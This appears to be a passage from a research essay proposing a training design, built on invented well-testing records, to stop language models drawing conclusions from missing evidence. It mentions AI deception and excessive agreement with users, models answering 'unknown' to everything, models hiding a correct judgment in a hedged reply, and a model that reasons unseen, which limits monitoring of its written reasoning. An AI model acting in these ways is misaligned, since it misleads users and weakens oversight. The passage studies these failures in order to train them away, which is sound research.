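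Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, since a method can carry over from advice to blackmail scenarios and still fail in many other situations.

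In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours.

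However, the agents needed benchmarks to measure their progress, and no published benchmark appears to isolate the positive form of the argument from ignorance. All these results also concern a model's conduct rather than how it weighs evidence. A model could learn from ethical examples to be honest about its uncertainty and still misjudge what a failed search shows.

### A proposed training design

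Nobody appears to have tested the design proposed here as a whole. It trains a model on records that differ only in the evidence that settles a claim or leaves it open. The table shows an example with two opposite claims about twelve wells. "Clean" means a well's nitrate level is within the legal limit.

| Evidence in the record | "All twelve wells are clean" | "At least one well is not clean" |
|---|---|---|
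| A laboratory tested every well and found them all clean | Settled as true | Settled as false |
| A laboratory found too much nitrate in one well | Settled as false | Settled as true |
| The samples spoiled before anyone could test them | Open | Open |
| A monitor that would very probably have detected excess nitrate found none | Open, probably true | Open, probably false |

Every record except the one with the contaminated well could also include the sentence "Nobody has reported excess nitrate in any well." This sentence would then appear with every label across the two claims, so the model couldn't choose a label by spotting it. The opposite claims also cover both forms of the argument from ignorance, because the sentence means that nobody has disproved "All twelve wells are clean" and that nobody has proved "At least one well is not clean".

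The record with the spoiled samples should give no reason to think either that the wells are clean or that they are contaminated. Some records should also leave out the evidence without saying so, as CROWN-QA's digests do. Otherwise the model might overlook unmentioned gaps, as the fine-tuned legal model did when it convicted on every bare allegation.

The monitor record serves as a control, because a model that answers "open, no idea" to every incomplete record would get it wrong. A matching record could describe a monitor that misses most contamination, so the lack of an alert would hardly change the probability, as with a clean result from the weak drug test. These records would teach the model to base its confidence on how thorough the search was.

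Every label should have a date, and some records should come in earlier and later versions. For example, the March version of a record might include only the news that the samples spoiled, while the June version also includes a laboratory's tests of new ones. Questions about both months would train the model to report what the evidence showed at the time, not to treat "open" as a permanent property of a claim. Real conjectures would work too, as long as someone rechecks their labels before each round of training.

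Invented records should go in the prompt, and training should compute the loss only on the model's answers. Otherwise the model might learn facts about wells that don't exist. Slocum and colleagues found that models absorbed false claims from conversations less when training covered only the assistant's replies than when it covered both sides. The replies should still say "according to this record" where a reader might mistake an invented fact for a real one.

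The sample answers should explain why the evidence does or doesn't settle the claim, since Kutasov and colleagues got better results from examples that included reasons. During reinforcement learning, the model would give a probability for each status and then write an ordinary answer. The three-way score would reward the probabilities, and a separate check would penalise an answer that doesn't match them. Without that check, the model might judge a claim open but not make this clear in its reply, as happened when users asked models about new research questions.

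| Feature of the design | Known failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Opposite claims about the same records | Relying on phrases such as "nobody has found" |
| Gaps that the record doesn't mention | Convicting on a bare allegation, or treating a digest as a full index |
| Sound arguments from missing evidence | Answering "unknown" to everything |
| Dated labels | Calling a question open after someone has settled it |
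| Separate "I don't know" and "nobody knows" answers | Confusing a gap in the model's knowledge with an open question |
| A check that the answer matches the judgment | Hiding a correct judgment in a hedged reply |
| Tests on new subjects and on decisions | Learning the training format without the principle |

The last row matters most for judging the results. A developer could train on science and contracts, then test on criminal cases and philosophy written by different authors with different sentence patterns. This is necessary because a model may do well only on cases like those in its training, as the fine-tuned legal model did. Some tests should also require the model to make a decision, such as whether to reopen the wells, because a model that states a fact correctly may still not act in line with it.

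Testers shouldn't rely on the model's written reasoning to find out whether it has stopped arguing from ignorance. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Comparing the tested model's answers in the strong-monitor and weak-monitor cases would show whether the quality of the search affects them, even if the model never explains how.

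To find out which features help, a developer could train several copies of the model, each without one feature, and compare them on the same tests. For instance, if the copy without the monitor records called more claims "open" when the evidence strongly favoured one side, that would be good evidence that those records prevent excessive caution. Training needs labels that people can agree on, so philosophical questions would have to stay in the test set, graded on the model's reasoning and its account of expert opinion.
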